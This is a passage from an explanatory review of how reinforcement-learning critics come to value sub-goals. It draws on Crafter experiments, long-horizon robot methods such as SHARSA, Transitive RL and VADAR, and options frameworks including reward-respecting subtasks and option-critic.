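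Kim and colleagues trained a network to estimate the value of actions, then fitted a weighted sum of 19 features to its estimates for each situation. The features covered the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. They used this sum as a potential for shaping the reward, continued training and repeated the process. The passenger being in the taxi had the largest weight, averaged over ten runs. In another version with a weight for every pair of features, pairs that included that feature also had consistently high weights.

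The ranking of all 19 weights is partly arbitrary, because the passenger is always in exactly one place and the taxi always has exactly one destination. Raising all the passenger weights by 5 and lowering all the destination weights by 5 would change the ranking but leave every prediction the same. Comparing only the passenger weights avoids this problem. Being in the taxi still ranks above waiting at any of the four stops, so the critic has assigned value to a condition that earns no reward of its own.

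The Taxi result doesn't show that one distant reward is enough. Kim and colleagues also tried a version with only the reward for delivery and the penalty for illegal actions, and report that it did not work well at all. The formula's weights show only correlations, like the piece weights fitted to AlphaZero's predictions. Naderi and colleagues' method is stronger in this respect because it changes a feature and measures the response.

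### How the values develop during training

Naderi and colleagues repeated the tests for achievements on critics saved throughout training. The results were erratic at first, when the agent had never completed an achievement, but the expected order became more common as it began to succeed. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed each of five achievements at different points in training.

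| Training steps | Drink water | Eat a cow | Collect iron | Mine a diamond | Eat a ripe plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25.1 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 60.9 | 92.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 million | 85.0 | 91.5 | 76.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 95.0 | 98.3 | 93.4 | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 30.5 | 20.3 |
| 100 billion | 97.2 | 100 | 100 | 41.7 | 52.8 |

Each row comes from a single training log entry, so small differences mean little. For example, the agent from 10 billion steps mined a diamond in 35.0% of the 10,000 later episodes.

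As in the forager's table, a critic learns the value of a diamond only after the agent has mined one, which requires an iron pickaxe. The game rewards the earlier stages, so the agent can learn to make tools without first reaching a diamond by luck.

The agent is also slow to learn the value of plants because their reward is delayed. It must plant a sapling and then keep both itself and the plant alive until the fruit ripens, which Hafner notes can take many hundreds of steps. If the fruit is 300 steps away, the reward for eating it adds at most 0.05 to the value of planting. That increase is small compared with the other rewards available early in an episode, and the critic has to detect it despite the accidents that can happen before the fruit ripens.

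### The inventory as a record of past rewards

The critic's estimate starts high in each episode and falls as the agent collects achievements, as it should, because fewer rewards remain. In one episode it was close to zero by step 300, when the agent had completed almost everything except mining a diamond, and it rose again when the agent found one at step 610. But the agent has no memory, so the estimate can depend on past achievements only through signs of them in the current observation.

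Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory. From each of the 10,000 episodes, they took one observation a fifth of the way through and another four-fifths through, then swapped only their inventories. In 89.06% of the pairs, the later inventory produced a lower estimate in both observations. Carrying more tools therefore usually lowers this critic's estimate of future reward.

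The forager's estimate, by contrast, rose when it picked up the stick. The stick earned no reward, while a new tool in Crafter earns 1 immediately and then leaves one fewer reward to collect. Making the tool can still be a good choice when the predicted value falls. If the estimate is 5 before the agent makes a pickaxe and 4.2 afterwards, the TD error is 1 + 0.99 × 4.2 − 5, or about 0.16, which is positive and so reinforces the action.

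The critic is relying on a correlation, since a full inventory does not cause rewards to run out. The correlation is usually reliable, because in normal play the agent has tools only if it has already earned the rewards for making them. But it can also mislead the critic. Naderi and colleagues found that when stone was in view, the critic typically gave a lower value to an agent with a wooden pickaxe, which can mine the stone, than to an agent without one.

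This result limits what the other tests can establish. Changing an observation shows which features affect the critic's estimate, but not whether the critic has learned why they matter. The results support the conclusion that the critic has learned how the value of some things depends on others, which is narrower than Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that it contains an implicit model of the game's world. The critic could produce all the expected orderings with features such as "diamond and pickaxe" or "thirsty and near water", without being able to predict what the agent would observe next. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the critic has no map of places outside its view and that compressing a situation into a single number may be too restrictive.

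### Why the agent walked into lava

In 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Just before it did so, food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of these episodes, but health was still full in 57.2% of them, and the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84%.

In this version of the game, walking into lava ends the episode without any penalty. An agent that has collected every achievement can gain reward only by recovering health, which it must lose first. Losing one point of health and recovering it 26 steps later gives a discounted reward of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁶, or about −0.02. An agent that starts at full health with no water and slowly dies of thirst loses about 0.4 in discounted reward. An agent loses nothing by walking into lava, so that is the better choice if it cannot expect enough reward to make up for the losses ahead.

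TD learning can reinforce this behaviour. Suppose the critic estimates a state's value at −0.1 and the agent steps into lava, ending the episode. The reward and the value of the finished episode are both 0, so the TD error is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, and the step becomes more likely. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed", but the reward rule and the discount factor are enough to explain what the agent does.

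Some of these deaths may have been accidents. In another game with lava, *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports an agent that took a fatal step from a position its critic valued at 0.76. The critic had separately learned that the step was worth about zero, but the position's value was based on the best action available there. So we can't tell from a single estimate for each situation whether the agent had a better option when it stepped into the lava.

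The agent often died in lava while it still had achievements left to earn. It died this way in 78.0% of the episodes in which it had mined a diamond and 64.2% of those in which it had not. About three-fifths of its lava deaths came in episodes without a diamond. Discounting may explain many of these, since even a diamond it is certain to get 300 steps later adds only 0.05 to the agent's value, too little to outweigh much loss of health along the way.

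The result also depends on how the software scores death in lava. In Hafner's original code, lava sets health to zero and the agent is penalised for every point it loses, so stepping in at full health brings a penalty of 0.9. That makes lava worse than a slow death from thirst. According to Naderi and colleagues, Craftax-Classic ends the episode without penalising the lost health. As with potential-based shaping, rewards for changes in health can favour an early death if the final step does not subtract the value of the agent's remaining health.

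Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. It stopped ending episodes this way, and it mined diamonds and ate ripe plants more often. For the original agent, survival was itself a sub-goal, valuable only while it was likely to lead to achievements or protect health with little downside. The agent stopped pursuing survival when it lost this value, although other agents can keep pursuing sub-goals that are no longer useful.

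In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) found the same effect in Craftax-Classic with a different agent that had a memory. Without a death penalty, the agent ended episodes early once it could unlock no more achievements. With a penalty of 10, it lived much longer and completed more of the difficult achievements. Agents trained with this penalty also learned behaviour that no achievement rewards. For instance, when its energy was low, one agent built a shelter on the water and slept there, out of reach of the monsters that come out at night.

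## Long robot tasks: how far value can be passed back

The Crafter agent was slow to learn about rewards hundreds of steps away, and robots face longer delays. A robot receives new motor commands many times a second, so crossing a maze or loading a dishwasher can take hundreds or thousands of steps, often with a single reward at the end. Sub-goals can emerge in such tasks only if value can be passed back that far and still help the robot choose between actions.

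### Delay, discounting and error

In a task of 500 steps with a reward of 1 at the end, a critic that learns like the forager's passes value back one step per episode, so the value of the first situation stays at 0 until the 500th successful episode. Replaying stored experience reduces the number of episodes needed, but value still has to pass through 500 updates, one after another.

Discounting then makes the value small. With γ at 0.99, the reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, at the start. The difference between a good action and one that wastes a step is smaller still, at 1% of that value, or 0.000066. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the reward worth 0.61 at the start, but it also lets errors spread further.

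Suppose that every update leaves an error of size ε. Each situation inherits the error of the next one, multiplied by γ, and adds its own. If the errors all have the same sign, the total can approach

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

The worst-case error is 100ε when γ is 0.99 and 1,000ε when it is 0.999. With γ at 0.99, an ε of 0.001 could produce an error of 0.1, about 15 times the correct value at the start of the task. Random errors partly cancel, so the actual error can be smaller. But an agent that bases its targets on the action with the highest estimated value tends to select overestimates, which do not cancel.

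Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this build-up in an artificial task that works like a combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the lock opens. The training data covered all the states evenly, so the agent did not have to explore. One learner bootstrapped from the next step, and another added up 64 actual rewards before using a prediction.

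As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the other learner's. Both had similarly small TD errors, which meant only that neighbouring predictions agreed. The one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and the gap widened with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little.

### Why the values can diverge

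The formula above sets a limit on the error, but the error may have no limit when an agent combines bootstrapping, function approximation and learning from another policy's data. Sutton and Barto call these three together the deadly triad.

The problem can occur even in a critic with a single weight, w. Suppose the critic values one situation at w and the next at 2w. Neither leads to any reward, so w should be 0. If w starts at 1, with a step size of 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the target for the first situation is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises w to 1.098. That also raises the value of the second situation, which raises the next target. After 100 such updates, w is above 11,000.

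An agent that learned from its own behaviour would go on to the second situation each time, find no reward there and lower w. One pass through both situations would shrink w by about a third. But if another policy collected the data, it may have acted differently in the second situation. The data would then not show what the agent's own action leads to, so w would never be corrected. Storing the two values in separate table entries would also prevent the growth, because raising one value would not raise the other. Monte Carlo targets would prevent it too, because they would stay at the actual return of 0.

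Many robot experiments use offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. Offline learning with a neural network and TD targets combines all three ingredients. Designers slow the feedback by computing targets from an older copy of the critic, and they keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour so it doesn't choose actions whose values nobody has tested.

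### Shortening the chain

Park and colleagues tested whether more data could overcome these problems. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of four simulated tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In two tasks, a robot arm had to solve a light-switching puzzle, with 20 buttons in one and 24 in the other. In the third, an arm had to arrange eight cubes, and in the fourth, a humanoid had to cross a giant maze. The recordings showed robots pressing buttons, moving cubes or wandering at random. The critic also took the desired final state as input, so it could estimate value for any goal.

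None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters did not solve the problem. The same methods generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the length of the task caused the failures.

Bootstrapping from several steps ahead improved results on many tasks, with no other change to the networks or training. Splitting the policy in two also helped, but on different tasks. A high-level policy chose a state to reach a fixed number of steps later, and a low-level policy chose the motor commands to get there. Park and colleagues combined both changes in a method called SHARSA. It learns from the recordings which states robots tend to reach next, proposes several, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It was the only approach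 to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not fully solve all of them.

SHARSA took candidate sub-goals from experience and used learned values to choose among them, without being given a list of useful ones. This partly supports the idea that sub-goals can emerge, but the designers built the two levels and set the number of steps between sub-goals. The next section covers options, a more general way to shorten the horizon.

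Longer jumps also have a drawback. When a target spans 50 recorded steps, the first action's estimated value depends partly on what the recorded robot did in the other 49, so the target works best when those actions were good. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can discard information that no algorithm could recover. For example, two short segments may look equally good even though only one leaves the robot able to finish the task.

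### Joining two half-journeys

Jumping 50 steps at a time reduces a chain of 500 updates to 10, but a chain of 5,000 still needs 100. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, used a method whose chain grows much more slowly. Their critic estimates V(s, g) = γᵈ, where d is the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g. A journey through some midpoint w can't be shorter than the best journey, so

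V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route. For a journey of 500 steps with a midpoint at 250, each half has a value of 0.081, and their product is 0.0066, as before. Once the critic has the values of one-step journeys, it can compute those of two steps, then four, then eight, reaching 512 steps after nine doublings.

Choosing the midpoint is difficult because a search over all states for the highest product would tend to find one that the critic overvalues. Park and colleagues instead pick a random state between the start and the goal on the same recording. They penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which moves the result toward the better midpoints without an explicit search. The table compares average success rates on three tasks from the earlier study. These tasks can take up to 3,000 steps.

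| | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13% | 37% | 51% |

One-step TD did badly on all three tasks, but two other methods matched Transitive RL without using midpoints. Monte Carlo learning did so in the maze, and TD learning with a jump length tuned separately for each task did so on all three. Transitive RL has the advantage of not needing this tuning.

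The midpoints are sub-goals only in the calculation. The finished policy receives the final goal and acts to reach it without specifying any intermediate state. Value can therefore pass back through thousands of steps without anyone marking the useful stages. However, the critic could treat any state as a separate target, which is part of the third sense of sub-goal, because its designers gave it a goal as an input. That ability did not emerge from learning.

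Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, identified two weaknesses in the method. First, it overestimates value when an action's outcome depends on luck. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to a place one step from the goal or to a place ten steps from it. With γ at 0.99, the true value is 0.938, but joining recorded steps gives 0.980 because the method treats the lucky outcome as one the robot could have chosen. More data does not remove this error. Second, a start and a goal that never occur in the same recording receive no training.

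One-step TD learning handles both cases because it averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes and can link separate experiences, as the forager did when it valued a sharp stone by the food it led to. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added a one-step target for goals taken from anywhere in the data. Average success rose from 32.5% with Transitive RL to 42.2% in mazes with random teleporters, from 9.8% to 35.2% when the recordings contained only short pieces of each route, and from 55.2% to 72.7% on ten standard tasks. These gains suggest that long-distance methods still need one-step bootstrapping, even though it is a poor way to carry value over long distances.

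### Flattening a hierarchy into one policy

A robot may not need sub-goals when it acts, even if they help it learn. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, examined this with HIQL, an earlier method that trains one value function and derives two policies from it. The high-level policy outputs sub-goals, and the low-level policy selects actions to reach them.

Nearby sub-goals make actions easier to compare. When the goal is 500 steps away and γ is 0.99, a wasted step changes the value by 0.000066, which errors in the critic can easily hide. When a sub-goal is 10 steps away, the same mistake changes the value by about 0.009. Zhou and Kao tested how much of the hierarchy's advantage this explains, using a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze. A single policy succeeded 16% of the time when its actions were judged by the distant goal, and 55% when they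 were judged by progress toward a sub-goal. The full hierarchy succeeded 90% of the time.

They attribute much of the remaining gap to the data. A recording contains many good actions for reaching places the robot soon reached, but few for reaching a distant goal. Their method, SAW, first trains a policy on nearby goals, then trains a second policy, which receives only the final goal, to copy the first. For each copied action, the sub-goal is a state the robot reached in the recording, and the training gives more weight to states closer to the final goal. Across 20 datasets, this single policy matched or beat the methods they compared it with, including hierarchies.

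A robot can therefore move efficiently from one stage of a task to the next without having a separate representation of each stage. In that case, it has sub-goals in the second sense but not the third.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why values may be a poor basis for the third sense. Hierarchies such as HIQL represent each sub-goal for the low-level policy using features the critic has learned. For an agent on a number line, a goal one step to the left has the same value as a goal one step to the right. A critic that keeps only the distance to the goal predicts value perfectly, but the policy cannot determine from the critic's features which way to go.

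Hyeon and colleagues then gave simulated robot arms correct sub-goals from a planner. A low-level policy that used the critic's features was much less successful than one that learned its own features, even though the critic's values rose reliably along the best route. This supports the objection that a prediction of how well things are going does not specify what to do next.

Other researchers keep the hierarchy and improve its value estimates. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, trained a high-level policy that sets a new sub-goal at fixed intervals. The value of a sub-goal changes as the low-level policy gets better at reaching it. Their critic accounts for the steps left before the next choice, so it can update the sub-goal's value at every step. On a task that combines walking with moving an object, their method succeeded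 32.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for an older hierarchical method. These sub-goals have their own targets and stopping times, but the designers supplied that structure.

### Training the critic on supplied sub-goals

VADAR, short for value disaggregation, uses sub-goals specified by people or by vision-language models, which interpret both images and text. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to simulated manipulation tasks, including long kitchen tasks. Suppose a robot must pick up a pan, put it in the sink and turn on the tap. After every step, a program or a vision-language model checks which of these sub-goals are complete. The critic predicts a separate value for each sub-goal, and every step of experience trains all of these predictions. For each sub-goal, the reward is −1 per step until it is complete and a small positive number afterwards.

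At the start, picking up the pan may be 30 steps away and turning on the tap 300 steps away, so the critic can learn the value for the pan long before the value for the tap. The policy never receives a sub-goal as input. It learns to increase a weighted sum of the values, which by default includes the later sub-goals but not the current one. When the policy pursued only the current sub-goal, VADAR did no better than conventional methods that take one sub-goal at a time. A robot that learns only to grasp a pan may hold it in a way that makes the next stage harder.

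VADAR was the only method to learn to load a dishwasher reliably, and in a pan-soaking task it succeeded nearly twice as often as the next best method. To find out why, Saxena and colleagues trained the critic on all the sub-goals but let the policy use only the value of the final goal. This policy had the same objective as one trained with a single final reward, but it did much better on the kitchen tasks and came close to the full method on several tasks. The intermediate sub-goals must have helped by improving the critic's prediction of the final outcome.

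Saxena and colleagues suggest that this happens because all the values share a network. Features that the critic learns for predicting near outcomes, such as whether the gripper is holding the pan, can then be used to predict distant ones. One comparison is consistent with this hypothesis. When they added the sub-goal rewards together and trained a single value on the total, the robot failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks, so the benefit seems to depend on predicting the sub-goals separately.

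In another test, a fixed policy trained to imitate demonstrations proposed four short action sequences, and the critic chose one. In a tea-arranging task, VADAR's critic raised success from 23% to 55%, while a critic trained only on the final reward left it at 23%. In a tool-hanging task, success rose from 32% to 77% with VADAR's critic and to 44% with the other. This test is less informative about the final-goal value because VADAR's critic also used its intermediate values and checked which sub-goals were complete.

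VADAR is evidence that some long tasks still need supplied sub-goals, at least during training. The critic trained with only the final reward had the same kind of network and the same starting policy, but it did not learn equally useful features in the time available. The starting policy also came from demonstrations, which gave the robot some chance of reaching the reward at all.

### Skills that appear before any reward

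Without demonstrations, an agent may never reach the reward. Every reward it has received is then 0, so a critic that predicts 0 everywhere has no TD errors to learn from. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, measured this problem in three tasks for a simulated robot arm: putting a lid on a box, moving a block to another bin and inserting a peg into a hole. In each task, random actions produced no success in 75 million steps. A standard algorithm rewarded only near the goal rarely reached it.

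Their own method uses no reward. The agent receives one observation of the goal, such as the block in the correct bin, and tries to reach it in every trial. Its critic produces one list of numbers for the current state and action, and another for a possible future state. Contrastive learning trains the two lists to match if that state came later in the same trial, and not to match if it came from elsewhere. The policy chooses actions whose lists best match the goal's list.

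These matches were useful even before the agent had ever reached the goal. The arm learned to move its hand around, then to push the block, and then to pick it up, and only later put the block in the right place. The first success came after an average of 3,197 trials with the box, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. The method did better than both a version that also practised on easier goals chosen by people and a standard algorithm with detailed rewards for progress. Different training runs found different solutions. In one, the arm flicked the block into the other bin, while in another it lifted the block and put it down gently.

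These results support the idea that intermediate skills can emerge, since nobody supplied any sub-goals. But they do not show value passing back from a reward, because there was no reward and the critic learned from states that actually followed, without bootstrapping.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. Early in training, the critic represents all states with nearly the same numbers, so every state resembles the goal. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the policy acts as if this resemblance were a reward. When the agent visits a region without finding the goal, training makes the states there less similar to the goal, because what all states have in common does not help the critic tell them apart. Unvisited states then become more attractive. After the first success, the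 states on the successful path come to resemble the goal, and the agent repeats that path.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a maze with four rooms. They gave one patch of floor the same numbers as the goal, and the agent kept making detours to it even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite numbers, the agent avoided it. The neural network was not essential, since a version with a table instead went through the same phases in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But learning quickly did depend on sharing information between states. When they replaced each state's list of numbers with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

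On this account, an arm may push a block because pushing produces states that the agent has not yet ruled out, not because it has learned that pushing leads to the goal. The agent steers toward such states until it has visited them often enough, so they are temporary targets rather than steps that it values for leading to success. The experimenters had fixed the patch's numbers, so experience could not correct them. The detours to the patch are therefore different from the persistence of a sub-goal that no longer helps, although they look similar.

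The explanation may not fully account for the robot results. Bastankhah and colleagues studied mazes and the Tower of Hanoi, and scaled every list of numbers to the same length, which Liu and colleagues had not done with the robot arm. One of Liu and colleagues' results also fits the theory poorly. When they gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it moved toward the goal and got stuck, although the theory predicts that it would abandon the goal and go elsewhere.

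## Options: turning valued features into separate subtasks

Several of the robot methods worked better with sub-goals, but their designers had supplied either the sub-goals or the levels that used them. A value function does not provide this structure. It can assign a high value to a hallway or a tool, but it contains no behaviour for reaching the hallway, no rule for when to stop and no prediction of what it would take to get there. A sub-goal in the third sense needs the behaviour and the stopping rule, and an agent that plans ahead also needs the prediction.

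Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options in 1999 to fill this gap. An option consists of a policy and a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation. When an agent chooses an option, the option's policy selects every action until the option stops, and then the agent chooses again. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can compare "step left" with "go to the hallway" directly.

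Deciding which options to learn is difficult because the number of possible policies and stopping rules is immense. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists several qualities researchers want from a set of options, including better performance on a task, varied behaviour, exploration and transfer to other tasks. An option that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

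### Subtasks that keep the original reward

Many earlier methods trained each option on a reward of its own, such as −1 per step until the agent reached a chosen place. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the original reward instead and added a value for stopping in the right kind of situation. If the option stops after k steps in situation sₖ, the return for the subtask is

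R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ⁻¹z(sₖ)

The stopping value, z, starts from the agent's ordinary value estimate, which is a weighted sum of features:

V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Each feature can have its own subtask. For feature i, the stopping value replaces the current weight, wᵢ, with a bonus weight, w̄ᵢ, which is one of the highest values that wᵢ has had:

zᵢ(s) = V(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The agent therefore earns a bonus of (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s) for stopping where feature i is high. It learns the option by TD learning, and the option stops wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing the subtask.

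Suppose that food adds 0.70 to the forager's value estimate in a lean season but only 0.05 in a good one. In the good season, a place without food is worth 0.90, so a place with food has an ordinary value of 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. Its stopping value is 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60, which gives a bonus of 0.65 for reaching food. The forager can then learn a safe way to reach food before it badly needs any. No real return could be as high as 1.60, but the number is used only to train the option.

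The bonus is essential because without it the stopping value would equal the ordinary value estimate. The agent would then maximise the reward up to the stopping point plus the reward it expects afterwards, which is the main task again. Every feature would produce this same subtask, so the agent would learn several copies of one behaviour.

The weight also has to vary for the subtask to be useful. If food always added the same amount, the agent could learn that amount once, and planning would never need to change it. But when the weight rises in a lean season, many other values have to change quickly, and an agent that already has an option for reaching food can use it to work out the new values.

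### Two rooms and a costly field

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated grid with two rooms joined by a single hallway square. The agent starts in one room, and reaching the goal in the other gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A field lies between the start and the hallway, and each step that ends in the field gives a reward of −1. All other steps give a reward of 0. The best route goes around the field and reaches the goal on the 18th step, so with γ at 0.99 its return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

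The researchers chose the hallway as the feature to attain and set its bonus weight to 1. By moving randomly, the agent learned an option that goes around the field and reaches the hallway in 12 steps. In the second room, the option returns to the hallway from nearby squares but continues to the goal from squares closer to the goal. For comparison, the researchers trained an option that takes the shortest path to the hallway, straight through the field.

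To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of it, which predicts how much reward it will collect on the way and where it will stop. The agent learned its models from 50,000 random steps. The planner then repeatedly picked a square at random, looked ahead with each action and option, and kept the best result:

V(s) ← maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o)V(s′)]

Here r is the model's prediction of the discounted reward received while option o runs, and p is the probability that the option stops in s′, discounted for the time it takes to get there.

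Suppose the planner has already computed the value of the hallway, six steps from the goal, as 0.99⁵, or 0.951. With the option that avoids the field, one look-ahead from the start gives 0 + 0.99¹² × 0.951 = 0.843, the correct value. With single actions, the value must pass back through 12 squares, one update at a time, as it did in the forager's table. The shortest-path option also reaches the hallway in one look-ahead, but its model includes the penalty for crossing the field. Because that penalty comes before the goal, even one step in the field makes the total return negative, so the option doesn't help at the start.

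Planning eventually found the best policy in every case. It was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single actions alone, and slowest with the shortest-path option. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the shortest-path option may have slowed planning because adding any option raises the number of look-aheads per square from four to five, and this one was rarely part of a good route.

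The larger the bonus, the more reward the option gives up to attain the feature. With a bonus weight of 100, the learned option went through the field like the shortest-path option, and with a weight of 10 its behaviour was in between. With a weight of 0.1, the option still avoided the field, but in the second room it mostly headed for the goal instead of the hallway.

Even a very large bonus does not make the hallway a goal for the whole agent, because the planner evaluates each option using the original reward and the ordinary values. The bonus therefore does not change which route the agent prefers, unlike the forager's one-time bonus for picking up the stick.

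### Four rooms and unreliable movement

In a larger test, four hallways connected four rooms, and each move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. One room again contained an area of negative reward. Sutton and colleagues trained a reward-respecting option for each hallway and compared planning with these options to planning with three other sets. The first set took the shortest paths to the hallways. The second contained eigenoptions, which follow features of how the squares connect and ignore the task's reward. The third came from option-critic, a method that learns options from the main reward without separate subtasks.

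Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and the option-critic options. Planning with single actions alone started more slowly than with eigenoptions, but it ended with a slightly higher estimate for the starting square than any other method. Sutton and colleagues note that this difference may not be significant, because many of the estimates slightly exceeded the highest possible return. The results therefore support using options to plan faster, but not to reach a better final policy. In these grids, a policy of single actions can already earn the highest possible return.

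The experiments also leave open where the subtasks come from, because the researchers already knew that hallways mattered and chose those features themselves. Their method reduces the problem of finding useful options to that of finding useful features, which is easier to state but still unsolved.

### Learning options from the reward alone

Option-critic is a more direct test of whether one reward can produce separate sub-goals. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup introduced it in 2017. The designer chooses the number of options but not what they are for. The options start out random, and the agent adjusts each option's policy and stopping rule, and how it chooses among the options, to increase the return.

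*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways options can lose their purpose. They may shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option may grow until it covers the whole task. In both cases the agent is back to ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward does little to prevent this, because if a single policy can achieve the highest return, splitting it into useful parts adds no reward.

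*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) explains why the options shrink. Option-critic's stopping rule compares the value of continuing the current option with that of the best available option. The current option can't be worth more than the best one, so stopping never looks worse than continuing, and the rule drifts toward stopping at every step. If the agent explores when choosing options but not when deciding whether to stop, the rule can also do harm by keeping an option running when the agent would otherwise have tried another.

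In earlier experiments, option-critic reached a goal faster when it had more options, which seemed to show the benefit of behaviours that last for many steps. Liu and Jing checked this in a grid with four rooms and 104 open squares, and in one version gave the agent a reward of −1 for every step. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal after training, with a limit of 1,000. In the last column, the agents also took 10% of their actions at random during training, but not during testing.

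| Number of options | Learned stopping | Stopping after every step | Stopping after every step, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Adding options helped just as much when the agent had to choose again after every step, so the length of the behaviours cannot explain the improvement. The cause was a lack of exploration inside each option. The standard settings multiply small differences between actions by 250 before they affect the policy. An option therefore settles on the first action that looks better than expected, often before the critic has learned anything useful, and almost never tries the others.

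In about 60% of squares, a typical option had settled on an action that no optimal policy would choose. This figure stayed about the same however many options the agent had, but the chance that every option was wrong in the same square fell from 59% with one option to 4% with the largest set. The extra options acted as backups. Once the agent explored properly, it no longer needed them, and the last column shows that they made its performance worse.

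The same fix, adding random actions, also worked when the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Liu and Jing trained agents with one option for 500 episodes, then continued training each one both with and without random actions. After another 500 episodes, the agents that took random actions needed 55 steps on average, and the others needed 307. Random actions helped in all 350 pairs. With eight options, however, the agents that took random actions did slightly worse on average, needing 60 steps rather than 56.

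Learned stopping had inconsistent effects in this version of the task. With two options, agents that learned when to stop took 12% to 24% fewer steps near the end of training than agents that stopped after every step, but with eight options they took 11% to 37% more. The direction of the effect also varied in experiments with neural networks. These results apply only to option-critic's way of learning when to stop, so options learned in other ways could still help.

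Sutton and colleagues found a different weakness in the options that option-critic learned in their four-room test. The agent reliably reached the goal, but it rarely learned four distinct, useful options, and some options looked random in most of the grid. They attribute the lack of variety to the missing stopping bonus. Option-critic also learns mainly about the squares its options are likely to visit, while the planner in their test picked squares at random, so the test put option-critic at a disadvantage compared with methods that learned about the whole grid.

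Researchers have tried to keep options from getting shorter by penalising the agent for switching between them. This penalty, called a deliberation cost, can make options last longer, but it doesn't give each one a different purpose. Evidence from option-critic suggests that a return-maximising agent will not reliably divide its behaviour into reusable parts unless something besides the main reward favours the division.

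### Finding bottlenecks

Several methods let an agent find important places, such as hallways, from its own experience, without knowing in advance what a hallway is. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Barto proposed looking for places that appear on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. Özgür Şimşek and Barto later looked for places where an agent passes from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. With Alicia Wolfe, they also built a graph of the agent's recent moves and looked for points where few connections join two well-connected parts.

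Eigenoptions use the same connections without needing to pick out particular places. They are based on features that change as slowly as possible as the agent moves. In two rooms with a hallway between them, most moves stay within one room, so the slowest feature is low in one room and high in the other. An option that increases this feature takes the agent through the hallway in one direction, and an option that decreases it takes the agent back. Le Lan and colleagues found that TD learning can also favour slowly changing features, such as "in the valley", so a critic may already contain some of the features that options like these could use.

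*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) applied this approach to video games. Its agent, Wayfarer, trains three neural networks at the same time. The first learns slowly changing features from the screen, and the second learns two options for each feature, one to increase it and one to decrease it. The third uses the game's rewards to learn the value of each action and option in the current situation, and chooses among them.

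Some slow features are useless for this purpose. A countdown timer changes slowly, but the agent can't speed it up or stop it, so an option rewarded for changing it would earn reward without achieving anything. To avoid this, Wayfarer builds its features from information that helps predict which actions the agent took. As in potential-based shaping, the reward for each option is the change in a feature rather than its level.

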